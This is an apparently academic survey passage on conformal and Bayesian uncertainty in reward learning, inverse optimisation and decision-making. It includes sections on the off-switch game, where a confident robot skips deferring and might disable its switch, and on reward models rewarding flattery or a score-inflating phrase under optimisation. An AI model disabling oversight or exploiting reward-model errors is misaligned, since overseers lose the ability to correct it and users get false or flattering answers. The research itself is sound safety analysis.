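LatentCP-DPO trains its final policy on new pairs without labels. For each pair, it uses the least favourable margin in the latent set, so the policy gains nothing from preferences that the set doesn't support. Let z be the margin that the policy's own rewards give to A over B. If the label set contains only A, training maximises

log σ(z) − (γ/α)·max(z, 0).

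When a judge has chosen A, ordinary DPO uses only the first term, which keeps rising as z grows, so a single label can push the policy towards near-certainty. The second term penalises large margins. If γ is less than half of α, the sum of the two terms is highest when σ(z) = 1 − γ/α. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02, this is a preference probability of 80%.

If the label set contains both responses or neither, training maximises log σ(−|z|), which is highest at z = 0. Training therefore doesn't push the policy to change the relative odds of A and B from those in the reference policy.

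This caution makes the learned preferences less accurate. Suppose all the data concern a single pair and judges prefer A 95% of the time. With γ = 0.02 and plenty of calibration labels, the label set contains both responses, and the final policy learns to treat them as equally good. If judges prefer A 99% of the time, the label set contains only A, and the policy learns an 80% preference for A. Ordinary DPO would come close to the correct figure in both cases. More unlabelled pairs can't correct these errors, because they show which pairs occur but not how judges choose between them.

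Liu and colleagues prove that this bias can persist however large the unlabelled sample becomes. The bias was small in one of their simulations. The policy's average shortfall in KL-penalised reward fell from 5.66 × 10⁻⁴ with 128 unlabelled pairs to 2.73 × 10⁻⁵ with about a million, towards a limit of 2.66 × 10⁻⁵. In the worst cases they construct, the bias remains even with unlimited calibration data if the coverage levels stay fixed.

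In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model and rankings of six Nectar responses per prompt. They replaced Bradley–Terry with the Plackett–Luce model, in which a judge picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. To compare the trained policies, they built prediction sets from each policy's rewards at 50 coverage levels between 75% and 95%. The sets from LatentCP-DPO contained an average of 372 of the 720 possible rankings, 2.78% fewer than the 383 from ordinary DPO. LatentCP-DPO ordered 66.6% of response pairs correctly, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO.

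The smaller sets probably don't come from detailed knowledge of the rewards. With α = 0.30 and γ = 0.20, a candidate set of rewards stays if it gives the prediction set a probability of at least one third. Equal rewards for all six responses make every ranking equally likely, so they stay whenever the prediction set contains at least 240 of the 720 rankings. At 80% coverage, the sets from the trained policies averaged just over 300. For a set of that size, the training objective is highest when the policy treats all six responses alike. Even at γ = 0.28, only 28% of prompts had a set that settled the order of at least one pair. The improvement may therefore come mostly from discouraging confident preferences in general, which simpler kinds of regularisation also do.

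The results on HelpSteer2 were similar. LatentCP-DPO predicted 59.7% of the judges' choices and ordinary DPO predicted 58.4%. However, with 1,200 test pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. The method helped more when Liu and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels before training. Between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, ordinary DPO's accuracy on clean test labels fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while LatentCP-DPO stayed near 57.4%. This is good evidence that the method resists overfitting to wrong labels, although stopping ordinary DPO after the fourth pass would have avoided most of the loss.

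### Sets of objectives from decisions

People also reveal their preferences through unlabelled decisions. Inverse optimisation infers a person's objective from such decisions when the available options are known. It resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but each decision is the solution to an optimisation problem, such as finding the best route, rather than a sequence of actions in a changing environment.

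*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) uses conformal prediction to build a set of plausible objectives. Its running example is a company that recommends routes to drivers. The company knows which routes drivers took but not how undesirable each road seemed to them. Drivers may ignore routes that look bad to them, so the company wants to recommend routes that are fast and that also look good to drivers.

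A single decision usually fits many objectives. If a driver pays a $4 toll to save ten minutes, the choice makes sense for anyone who values an hour at $24 or more. Lin and colleagues therefore turn each decision into the set of all objectives that would explain it. They assume each objective is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as minutes and dollars. Doubling all the weights changes no decision, so only the direction of the weight vector matters.

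1. Fit one objective to the training decisions with any existing method.
2. For each held-out decision, find the objective closest to the fitted one that would make the decision optimal. The angle between the two is the nonconformity score. It is zero if the fitted objective already explains the decision.
3. Choose a threshold from these angles with the usual rank rule. The set consists of all objectives within that angle of the fitted one, which together form a cone.

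Suppose the fitted value of time is $30 an hour, or $0.50 a minute, and the threshold for 90% coverage is 12 degrees. With costs measured in minutes and dollars, the cone contains values from about $16 to $48 an hour. When a new driver makes a decision, there is at least a 90% chance that some value in this range explains it.

The range need not contain that driver's true value. A driver who values time at $100 an hour would also pay $4 to save ten minutes, but because $30 an hour explains the same choice, the choice counts as covered. Lin and colleagues point out that their method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction for the objective itself when every decision has only one explanation. Otherwise, the guarantee concerns only whether the range can explain the decisions.

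This can make the set misleadingly small. If every driver faces a free road that is also the fastest, any positive values of time and money explain every decision. All the angles are zero, and the cone shrinks to the single fitted objective, even if that objective is arbitrary. The coverage is perfect, but the decisions contain no information about how drivers trade time against money. A Bayesian posterior would remain as wide as the prior. A narrow cone therefore means that objectives close to the fitted one can explain most decisions, but the developer may still not know the true objective.

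### What the set of objectives improves

Lin and colleagues use the cone to recommend the option with the lowest worst-case cost. This can be better than trusting the fitted objective. In a simple example, one option costs 100 times as much as another under the true objective, but a standard fitting method converges to weights that make the two options tie. The company would then choose at random among these options and mixtures of them, with an average excess cost of 35. Any cone with a positive angle below 90 degrees contains objectives that break the tie, and the worst-case rule selects the lower-cost option.

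They also tested the method on two larger simulated problems, each with 1,000 decision-makers. In the shortest-path problem, people chose routes through a network with 120 unknown road costs. In the knapsack problem, they chose which of ten items to take within a weight limit. Each person's perceived costs or values were the true ones multiplied by a random factor between one half and two, plus noise. The table shows how much conformal inverse optimization reduced the gap between the recommended decision and the best one, compared with using the fitted objective alone. Each range spans the results for different coverage targets.

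| Problem | Reduction in the gap under the true objective | Reduction in the gap as people perceived it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 20.1–30.4% | 15.0–23.2% |
| Knapsack | 40.3–57.0% | 13.5–20.1% |

The method met its coverage targets in these tests and exceeded them with only 50 calibration decisions. Recommendations improved quickly as the coverage target rose from 0 to 50%, then stayed level or became slightly worse. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from considering a range of objectives, rather than from a high probability that the range explains the next decision. The method brought no benefit when there were only 160 decisions for fitting and calibration together.

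Lin and colleagues prove bounds on both gaps for a cone that explains every future decision. The bounds loosen as the objectives that explain the same decision lie further apart. For the gap under the true objective, they also assume that people's average perception is close to the truth. If all drivers wrongly believe a bridge is slow, their decisions will fit that belief, and calibrating on more of those decisions won't correct the error.

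### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The toll example is a case of non-identifiability, where different rewards predict exactly the same observations. Some of these differences are harmless, such as the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry rewards, which Liu and colleagues avoid by working only with differences between rewards. In sequential tasks, a reward could add a point whenever an agent enters a room and subtract it when the agent leaves. These changes cancel for every trip that ends outside the room, so they don't affect which of these trips is best.

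Other differences between rewards matter once the situation changes. Suppose the more accurate answer is also the more flattering one in every labelled comparison. A reward for accuracy and a reward for flattery then predict the same labels. But a policy that optimises the reward for flattery may start to produce flattering but false answers, which the comparisons never included.

A Bayesian posterior can't tell these two rewards apart either. If r₁ and r₂ give the data the same probability, Bayes' rule gives

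p(r₁ | data) / p(r₂ | data) = p(r₁) / p(r₂).

Their relative probability stays the same as in the prior, however many such labels the developer collects. The method in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers a distribution of rewards from demonstrations, has the same limitation. The paper states that the method recovers a distribution compatible with the demonstrations under the chosen prior and other modelling assumptions, not a unique true reward.

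A posterior still has one advantage over a conformal set here. It would show that both rewards remain possible, provided the developer included both among the candidates and gave each a reasonable prior probability. Conformal prediction for the labels would show no problem, since both rewards predict them equally well. LatentCP's set concerns only the margins of pairs like those in the calibration data. The two rewards agree on those pairs, so LatentCP would keep or drop both, and the set wouldn't reveal how much they differ on a flattering falsehood.

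*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) studies a person who faces the same decision many times, with some noise in each observation. When the objective is linear, more observations show more precisely which decision is best for that person, but they don't narrow the cone of objectives that make that decision optimal. The method therefore reports the cone along with its estimate of the decision.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often deal with the ambiguity by choosing one reward from those that fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines demonstrations from several imperfect experts and describes the set of rewards compatible with them. In one of its constructions, any action that no expert took must be worse by at least a fixed margin. This excludes degenerate rewards, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally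 good. But the researcher has to choose the margin, and an action may be missing from the demonstrations because no expert thought of it.

No method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to use conformal prediction to cover the rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning. The closest work, *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), instead uses it to set a threshold for when a learner should ask an expert what to do. The threshold is calibrated on states that the learner visits early in training, without expert labels. The paper treats the coverage formula as an idealised reference rather than a strict guarantee, because successive states depend on one another and the policy changes as it learns. Regular recalibration largely removed one of the method's benefits, which is that the learner asks the expert fewer questions as training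 proceeds.

A conformal method for inverse reinforcement learning could avoid the dependence between successive states by treating each person's whole demonstration as one calibration example. It could then measure how far the fitted reward is from the nearest reward that explains the demonstration, as Lin and colleagues do for single decisions. Its guarantee would be limited in the same way as theirs, because the nearest such reward may not be the true one.

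To reduce the ambiguity, the developer needs to observe decisions that would differ under the competing rewards. *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?* (2025) formalizes this for linear problems. Each possible best decision has its own cone of cost vectors, and the data only need to separate the cones that are still plausible, so the developer can choose well without learning the exact costs. In the toll example, offering drivers the same ten-minute saving for $4 again would add little, but offering it for $8 would separate those who value an hour at less than $48 from those who value it at more. For a reward model, the corresponding comparison is between an accurate answer that doesn't flatter and a flattering one that is wrong.

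## Choosing actions with a set or with a probability distribution

An agent can choose between responses using either a posterior over reward functions or a set of plausible ones. Often the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent needs only the average of the possible reward functions if it maximises expected reward and can't learn more about the reward before acting. Uncertainty matters when the agent is cautious or can ask someone before it acts.

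### Caution with a probability distribution

Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious reward by imagining an adversary. The agent believes that a response's reward r follows a distribution p. The adversary may replace p with another distribution to make the expected reward low, but pays β times the KL divergence of the new distribution from p. The lowest total of expected reward and payment is

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

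where the expectation uses the original p. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). The trainer then uses this value in place of the reward model's score. Unlike UARM's weights, which only shrink a response's advantage, it can change which response scores higher.

When β is very large, the adversary can hardly change p, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest reward possible under p. For an ensemble of reward models, these limits are the familiar rules of averaging the scores and taking the lowest one. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The formula reduces to this rule when p is a normal distribution, with 1/(2β) as the multiple.

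Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 5 and the other two at 1. The mean is 4.2. The pessimistic value is 4.06 for β = 10, 2.54 for β = 1 and 1.16 for β = 0.1. The normal formula gives about −10 for β = 0.1, far below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem in a similar example. They still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few models. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% with five models.

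These errors matter most when β is small. With β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 1 lowers the reward by 5 points, and one of 1.5 lowers it by more than 11. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the KL penalty coefficient, but a developer could choose the two separately.

Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't lead to this caution. Hahami and colleagues also start from a common Bayesian interpretation of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and get the opposite sign, μ + σ²/(2β), which favors uncertain responses. The best policy weights each response by e^(r/β), and averaging this weight over an uncertain reward gives high reward values more influence than low ones. The posterior describes the uncertainty, but the developer has to decide whether that uncertainty should count against a response.

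### Worst-case choice from a set

An agent can use a prediction set to make a worst-case choice by picking the response whose lowest plausible reward is highest, even though the set has no probabilities for an adversary to shift. If the 90% interval runs from 2 to 4 for response A and from 1 to 6 for response B, the agent picks A because 2 is more than 1. LatentCP-DPO applies the same principle to reward margins.

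If the developer instead treats both intervals as the middle 90% of normal distributions, A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.61, and B has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.52. Their pessimistic values are 3 − 0.18/β and 3.5 − 1.15/β, so B has the higher value once β exceeds about 1.9. The worst-case rule chooses A regardless of how likely B's higher rewards are.

This rule is right for an agent that wants the highest utility it can guarantee with probability 1 − α, a quantity called value at risk in finance. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that such an agent loses nothing by seeing only a well-chosen prediction set and choosing the action with the highest worst-case utility over that set.

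*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives a short proof, for a single case, that an agent can get the best guarantee by using a set to choose its action. A guarantee for an action is a value that its utility meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. If a set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, then the action's minimum utility over that set is a guarantee. Now let v be the best guarantee for the action. The states in which its utility is at least v form a set that contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, and its minimum utility over that set is at least v. So some set gives the best guarantee for each action, and the agent only needs the set for the action with the highest guarantee.

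With the normal distributions above, A guarantees 2.22 with 90% probability and B guarantees 1.55. The lower ends of the intervals, 2 and 1, are 95% guarantees, because only 5% of the probability lies below each. If the agent needs only a 70% guarantee, B is slightly better, at 2.70 compared with 2.68 for A. α therefore controls the agent's caution much as β does for the pessimistic value.

A correct posterior would give the same guaranteed utilities as a set, so the theorem doesn't make sets better than posteriors. Simeone also shows that an agent maximising average utility needs the posterior. The best set depends on the agent's utility function, since it contains the outcomes in which the chosen action achieves at least the guaranteed utility. An ordinary conformal interval, built without regard to the decision, can give a weaker guarantee. The conformal approach has the advantage that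 Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm needs only exchangeable data for its guarantee, which is again marginal.

*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) compared the two approaches on tutoring replies and peer reviews. In tutoring, the uncertainty was about which teaching strategy was right, such as giving a hint or asking a question. The Bayesian rule chose the reply with the highest expected utility over all strategies. The worst-case rule considered only the strategies in a conformal set and chose the reply whose lowest utility across that set was highest.

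The Bayesian rule tended to do better than the worst-case rule, which sometimes favoured generic replies, plausibly because a generic reply is rarely terrible under any strategy. Teachers disagree about which strategy is right, so there may be no single correct label for the set to cover. When an example had several labels, Daheim and Gurevych calibrated on all of them, which weakens the theoretical coverage guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

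### Covering several responses at once

Kiyani and colleagues assume that one unknown label, such as a patient's disease, determines the utility of every action. A reward model instead predicts a separate rating for each response. If an agent compares ten responses with 90% intervals and the misses are independent, all ten intervals are correct 35% of the time.

A developer can guarantee 90% coverage for all ten intervals together by setting the coverage of each to 99%, no matter how the misses are related. With normal errors, this makes each interval 57% wider than it would be at 90%. For 1,000 candidates, each interval would need 99.99% coverage, which takes at least 9,999 calibration cases. The developer can instead calibrate on the largest error among each prompt's candidates, but then judges have to rate every candidate. A posterior over reward functions covers all the candidates jointly,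 so the agent can compute the probability that one is better than the rest, but this probability is only reliable if the posterior is right.

Even if only the chosen response needs coverage, separate 90% intervals don't guarantee 90% coverage for it, as Zheng and Jin (2026) point out in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*. Suppose there are two responses, and each one's interval misses the true reward on a different 10% of prompts. If the interval is too high whenever it misses, an agent that picks the response with the best worst case may pick the overrated one each time. The interval for the chosen response would then miss on 20% of prompts.

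Zheng and Jin solve this by fixing the decision rule before the final calibration. They learn the rule from one part of the data, then calibrate on cases from another part where the recorded action matches the rule's choice. They give more weight to cases where that action was unlikely to be recorded. The final sets lead to the same choices as the learned rule, so the coverage guarantee applies to the outcome of the chosen action. With a reward model, a developer could instead let a fixed rule choose responses to a random sample of prompts and ask judges to rate only those responses.

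As with groups of prompts, coverage can still be much worse for a rare action, such as recommending surgery, than on average. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the guarantee to hold separately among the cases in which the agent takes each action. This is harder than ordinary group coverage because changing the prediction sets also changes which cases belong to each action. The method works for a finite list of actions, so it could help an agent choose whether to answer, refuse or ask, but it would not suit choosing among all possible answers.

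An agent may also care about what happens outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, study an agent that minimises expected loss when it knows only that the set contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α. The largest possible expected loss is

ℓ_in + α · max(ℓ_out − ℓ_in, 0),

where ℓ_in and ℓ_out are the action's largest losses inside and outside the set. Suppose response A gives medical advice that could be worth −20 if its interval misses, while B can never be worth less than 0. With α = 0.1, the lowest possible expected reward is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−20) = −0.2 for A, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 for B. The agent should now choose B, although A has the higher lower bound. Coverage puts no limit on the size of a miss, so the developer has to supply the figure of −20. Wang and Dobriban's derivation also assumes coverage for each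 individual input, while their practical algorithm guarantees only average coverage.

### Sequences and the value of information

The expected total reward over a sequence of steps is the sum of the expected rewards, but adding the lower ends of the steps' 90% intervals doesn't generally give the lower end of a 90% interval for the total. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, and the interval for each step is the predicted reward plus or minus 1. Adding the lower ends gives a total 10 points below the prediction. If the errors are independent and normal, this is far too cautious, because a 90% interval for the total is only about ±3.2. But if each step has an independent 10% chance of a reward 100 points below its prediction, the total falls below the sum of the lower ends 65% of the time.

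The intervals for the individual steps are the same in both cases, so the agent can't use them to tell which case applies. With a posterior, it can add up the rewards under each plausible reward function and look at the distribution of totals. A developer using conformal prediction has to calibrate on the totals of whole sequences.

An agent also cannot compute the expected value of information from intervals alone. In the earlier example, A has an expected reward of 3, and B has an expected reward of 3.5 and an interval from 1 to 6. An agent maximising expected reward chooses B, but if it could first learn B's exact reward, it would switch to A whenever that reward was below 3. With the normal distribution for B, this information is worth 0.39 points on average. If B's reward is certain to be 3.5, the information is worth nothing, and if it is 1 or 6 with equal probability, the information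 is worth 1 point. All three distributions fit B's interval. The two intervals show only that choosing A could earn at most 4 points less than choosing B, and choosing B at most 3 points less than choosing A.

### When to let a person decide

The off-switch game applies the same calculation to human oversight. A robot can carry out an action with unknown value u to a person, do nothing for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. A perfectly rational person allows the action only if u is positive. For the robot, deferring is therefore worth

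E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

more than its best choice without the person. This difference is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad values of u, because the person's decision can then correct a mistake.

If the robot's belief about u is normal with a mean of 1, deferring is worth 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2, but only 0.004 when it is 0.5. If the person sometimes errs, choosing between the action and doing nothing according to the Bradley–Terry model, they have a 27% chance of blocking an action worth 1 point. Deferring is then worth 0.21 with the wider belief and −0.23 with the narrower one. A confident robot would therefore act without deferring to the person, even if its confidence were wrong.

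*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds communication from the human and finds that, when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if the robot is uncertain.

This makes misspecification dangerous, because a posterior that has narrowed around the wrong reward gives the robot little reason to defer. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. In their game, the person's decision is also the only source of information about u. If the robot could learn about u in another way, it might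 disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

### Asking when the set leaves the choice open

A robot can use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help, without a probability distribution over rewards. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called KnowNo, for robots that use a language model to plan. For example, someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model lists possible actions, plus an option for anything not listed, and gives each a probability. The prediction set contains the options whose probabilities meet a threshold calibrated on earlier examples. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

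If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses a wrong plan only when the set leaves out the right option. A set with 85% coverage therefore guarantees that at least 85% of plans are correct. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, 87% of plans were correct, and the robot asked for help in 67% of cases. The guarantee also holds with a weaker planner, because the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, 87% of plans were again correct, but the robot would have asked in 86% of cases.

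For tasks with several steps, coverage at each step isn't enough, and each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues so calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest probability that the model gives to a correct action at any step. With the chosen probability, the resulting threshold keeps the correct action in the set at every step of a new task. In a food-sorting test with a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of tasks. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes as less plausible in sequential settings.

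Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of questions the robot asks and to relax the assumptions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes the language model to give wrong actions less probability when they would otherwise remain in the set alongside the right one. The robot then asks fewer questions, and the guarantee still holds because the new model is calibrated as usual.

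KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. In the kitchen test, the robot completed only 76% of tasks, although 87% of its plans were correct. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) instead gives a vision-language model descriptions of the predicted results of movements the robot can make, plus the option "none of the above". If the conformal set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If the set contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to demonstrate the movement and uses the demonstration for training.

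None of these rules compares the benefit of asking a question with the burden of interrupting someone. An agent deciding whether to take a single action could apply the conformal rule by asking whenever its set contains both positive and negative values of u. The table compares this rule with the expected benefit of asking a person who is never wrong.

| Distribution of u | 90% set | Conformal rule | Expected benefit of asking |
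|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 2 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Ask | 0.40 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.01 | −0.016 to 0.016 | Ask | 0.004 |
| 95% chance of 1, 5% chance of −100 | Only 1 | Act | 0.95 |

In the second case, the conformal rule interrupts someone with a question when almost nothing is at stake. In the third, it skips the most valuable question and takes an action with an expected value of about −4. A 99% set would include the −100 and lead to a question, but higher coverage would also cause more unnecessary questions in other cases.

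The two approaches therefore offer different guarantees. KnowNo limits how often the robot chooses a wrong plan, even if the language model's probabilities are badly wrong, but it doesn't limit how serious those mistakes are or how many questions the robot asks. In the off-switch game, deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting alone, whatever the robot believes. If the person can err, or if each question carries a penalty, the quality of the decision depends on how accurate the robot's beliefs about u and the person are.

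A developer could use conformal calibration to correct the width of a posterior, then use the posterior to decide which questions are worth asking. But the robot would then sometimes act while several options were still plausible, so KnowNo's guarantee would no longer apply. Correcting the width at 90% coverage also wouldn't reveal a 5% chance of disaster.

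## Why optimising against the reward model breaks coverage

A developer calibrates intervals on responses from one policy, then uses the reward model to produce a different policy. The new policy produces more high-scoring responses, so its output no longer resembles a random draw from the calibration pool, and exchangeability fails. The reward model's errors on these responses also tend to be overestimates, because a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimising for high scores selects for both.

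Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy optimisation may make their UARM intervals less reliable, because the calibration data come from the training distribution. Prinster and colleagues argue that conformal methods can give valid prediction sets for the actions of any fixed policy, but that using those sets to select a policy makes it depend on the calibration data, which "nullifies coverage guarantees".

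### Best-of-N with a simple reward model

Suppose the true reward R of a policy's responses follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model's score is S = R + E, where the error E is also standard normal and independent of R. Suppose also that judges report the true reward exactly, so the calibration errors are values of E. With plenty of calibration data, the 90% interval is S ± 1.645, and it covers the true reward for 90% of randomly chosen responses.

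Now apply best-of-N. Reward and error contribute equally to the variance of the score, so on average half of any score is error. Given S, the error is normal with mean S/2 and variance 1/2. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score is √2·M_N, where M_N is the largest of N independent standard normals. The winner's error is then (M_N + W)/√2, where W is another independent standard normal, and the interval covers the true reward when

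|W + M_N| ≤ 1.645·√2 ≈ 2.33.

| N | Average score of the winner | Average true reward of the winner | Coverage of S ± 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 75% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 19% |

Almost every miss is an overrated response. A developer who cares mainly about overrating might instead use the one-sided bound S − 1.28, which also has 90% coverage on random responses. Its coverage falls to 26% for the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, because its misses are all overrated responses, which are more likely to get the highest score. Choosing the response with the highest lower bound doesn't help either. The intervals all have the same width, so that response also has the highest score.

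The interval covers 98% of responses with a score of 0, 58% of those with a score of 3 and 31% of those with a score of 4. Average coverage is 90% because most responses score close to 0. Best-of-N shifts the policy towards high scores, where the interval missed most often even before selection.

Normally distributed errors are a fairly mild case. Suppose 1% of responses contain a phrase that adds 10 points to the score and nothing to the true reward. The calibrated threshold rises only from 1.645 to about 1.69. But 63% of batches of 100 candidates contain at least one response with the phrase, and one such response almost always gets the highest score.

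Selection also breaks coverage in real data. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of a drug discovery dataset. The nominal miscoverage was 1%, but more than 30% of the prediction sets containing only the label "active" were wrong. Compounds with these sets are the ones a chemist would want to pursue.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know the same effect from ranking projects by estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. In the example above, the expected disappointment with 100 candidates is 1.77 points. Checking that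 the reward model's errors average zero on the calibration set wouldn't reveal this, because the bias appears only when someone selects the candidate with the highest score.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which they treat an estimate as evidence about a value and shrink it towards what the analyst expected beforehand. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to the estimated effects of experiments.

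In the example, a Bayesian with the right prior who sees a score S computes a posterior for the true reward with mean S/2 and variance 1/2. The 90% credible interval is S/2 ± 1.16, and it covers the true reward 90% of the time whether N is 1 or 1,000. For a winner with a score of 3.55, the credible interval runs from 0.61 to 2.94, while the conformal interval runs from 1.91 to 5.20.

### Posteriors under selection

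The statistician Philip Dawid gave a general reason for this in 1994, which Senn (2008) quotes and examines in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*. A posterior already conditions on all the data. Someone who has seen all 100 scores knows which one is highest, so they learn nothing new from being told that a response won. Senn illustrated this by simulating batches of ten drugs in which the errors had four times the variance of the true effects. In theory, the expected true effect is then 0.2 times the observed one. Senn's estimate of this factor was 0.20 for the best-looking drug in each batch and 0.19 for a drug picked at random.

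This Bayesian result depends on the prior, and Dawid warned that convenient priors for problems with many unknowns often build in more knowledge than anyone has. In the reward example, suppose the developer assumes that true rewards have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The credible interval becomes 0.8·S ± 1.47, which shrinks the score too little. On random responses it covers 93%, so a routine check would suggest that the posterior is slightly cautious. With best-of-N, coverage falls to 86% for N = 10, 71% for N = 100 and 55% for N = 1,000. The interval still does better than S ± 1.645, but the developer has no coverage guarantee, and the check on random responses doesn't reveal the shortfall.

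The posterior also has to use all the scores. Responses to one prompt may share some of their quality, because some prompts are easier to answer well. A score of 3 is then weaker evidence of quality if the other candidates scored around 0 than if they also scored around 3. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) derives the size of the mistake from using only the winner's score. In one example, ten options share half of the variance in their true values, and the errors are independent with four times the variance of the true values. If the winner scores 3.25, the posterior mean from that score alone is 0.65. Accounting for the nine lower scores reduces it to 0.40. The winner's score alone would instead give too low an estimate if the errors were more strongly correlated than the true values, as they might be if a reward model overrates every answer on some topic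 by a similar amount.

Dawid's argument also assumes that the analyst sees what the selection left out. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes work by Mandel and Rinott on estimating a probability of success when the analyst sees only experiments with at least two successes. If the probability is the same in every experiment, the selection does change the correct inference. A developer who estimates a reward model's average error from user complaints alone has a similar problem.

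### The same repair without a prior

The comparison so far is unfair to conformal prediction, because only the Bayesian interval was centred on a shrunken score. If the developer centres the conformal interval on S/2 and recalibrates, the errors are R − S/2 = (R − E)/2. The calibrated threshold is then 1.16, which gives the same interval as the Bayesian method. Since R and E are independent normals with equal variance, their difference is independent of their sum S, so coverage stays at 90% for every N.

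The developer can find the factor of one half without knowing the prior, by regressing ratings on scores in a separate labelled sample. Training a reward model on ratings by least squares already pushes it towards something similar, because the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average rating given the information the model has about the response.

Marginal coverage therefore allows this failure but doesn't make it inevitable. The guarantee holds for both S ± 1.645 and S/2 ± 1.16 on random responses, so the developer can't use it to tell which interval will keep its coverage after selection. The narrower interval is the robust one in this example, but that may not hold in general. Coverage after selection depends on whether the chance of a miss stays the same as the score rises, and the calibration set contains little evidence about the highest scores. Of 1,000 calibration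 responses, only about ten are in the top 1%, where most winners of best-of-100 selection come from.

Shrinkage also fails if the highest-scoring responses have a different kind of error. A response that scores 10 because of the magic phrase would get an interval from 3.8 to 6.2 after halving, but its true reward is probably close to 0. A Bayesian who assumed normally distributed errors would report the same interval.

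### How bad it can get

With best-of-N, the winner's miscoverage is at most Nα, because the winner's interval can miss only if at least one candidate's interval misses, and each candidate's interval misses with probability at most α. If the candidates are independent draws for each prompt, the limit tightens to 1 − (1 − α)^N. With α = 0.1 and N = 10, this tighter limit is 65%, compared with 25% in the normal example.

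The same reasoning applies to any policy that makes no response more than B times as likely as the calibration policy does, with B = N for best-of-N. Such a policy's miscoverage is at most Bα, since the probability of producing a response whose true reward falls outside its prediction set can grow by at most a factor of B.

Reinforcement learning usually limits the KL divergence instead, which restrains the average change in probability but allows a few responses to become enormously more likely. To get a bound from it, replace each response with a record of whether its interval misses. Discarding information can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions. If the new policy is at divergence D from the calibration policy, and the judges are the same, its miscoverage q must satisfy

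q·log(q/α) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − α)) ≤ D.

The left side, written kl(q‖α), is the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions whose probabilities of yes are q and α. For α = 0.1, the inequality allows q to reach 26% at 0.1 nats and 69% at 1 nat. From log(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats onwards, it allows q to reach 100%, because a policy that produces only missed responses can be that close to the calibration policy.

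The normal example shows what might happen in a less adversarial case. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each response by e^(S/β). This raises the average true reward and the average error by 1/β each, at a KL divergence of 1/β².

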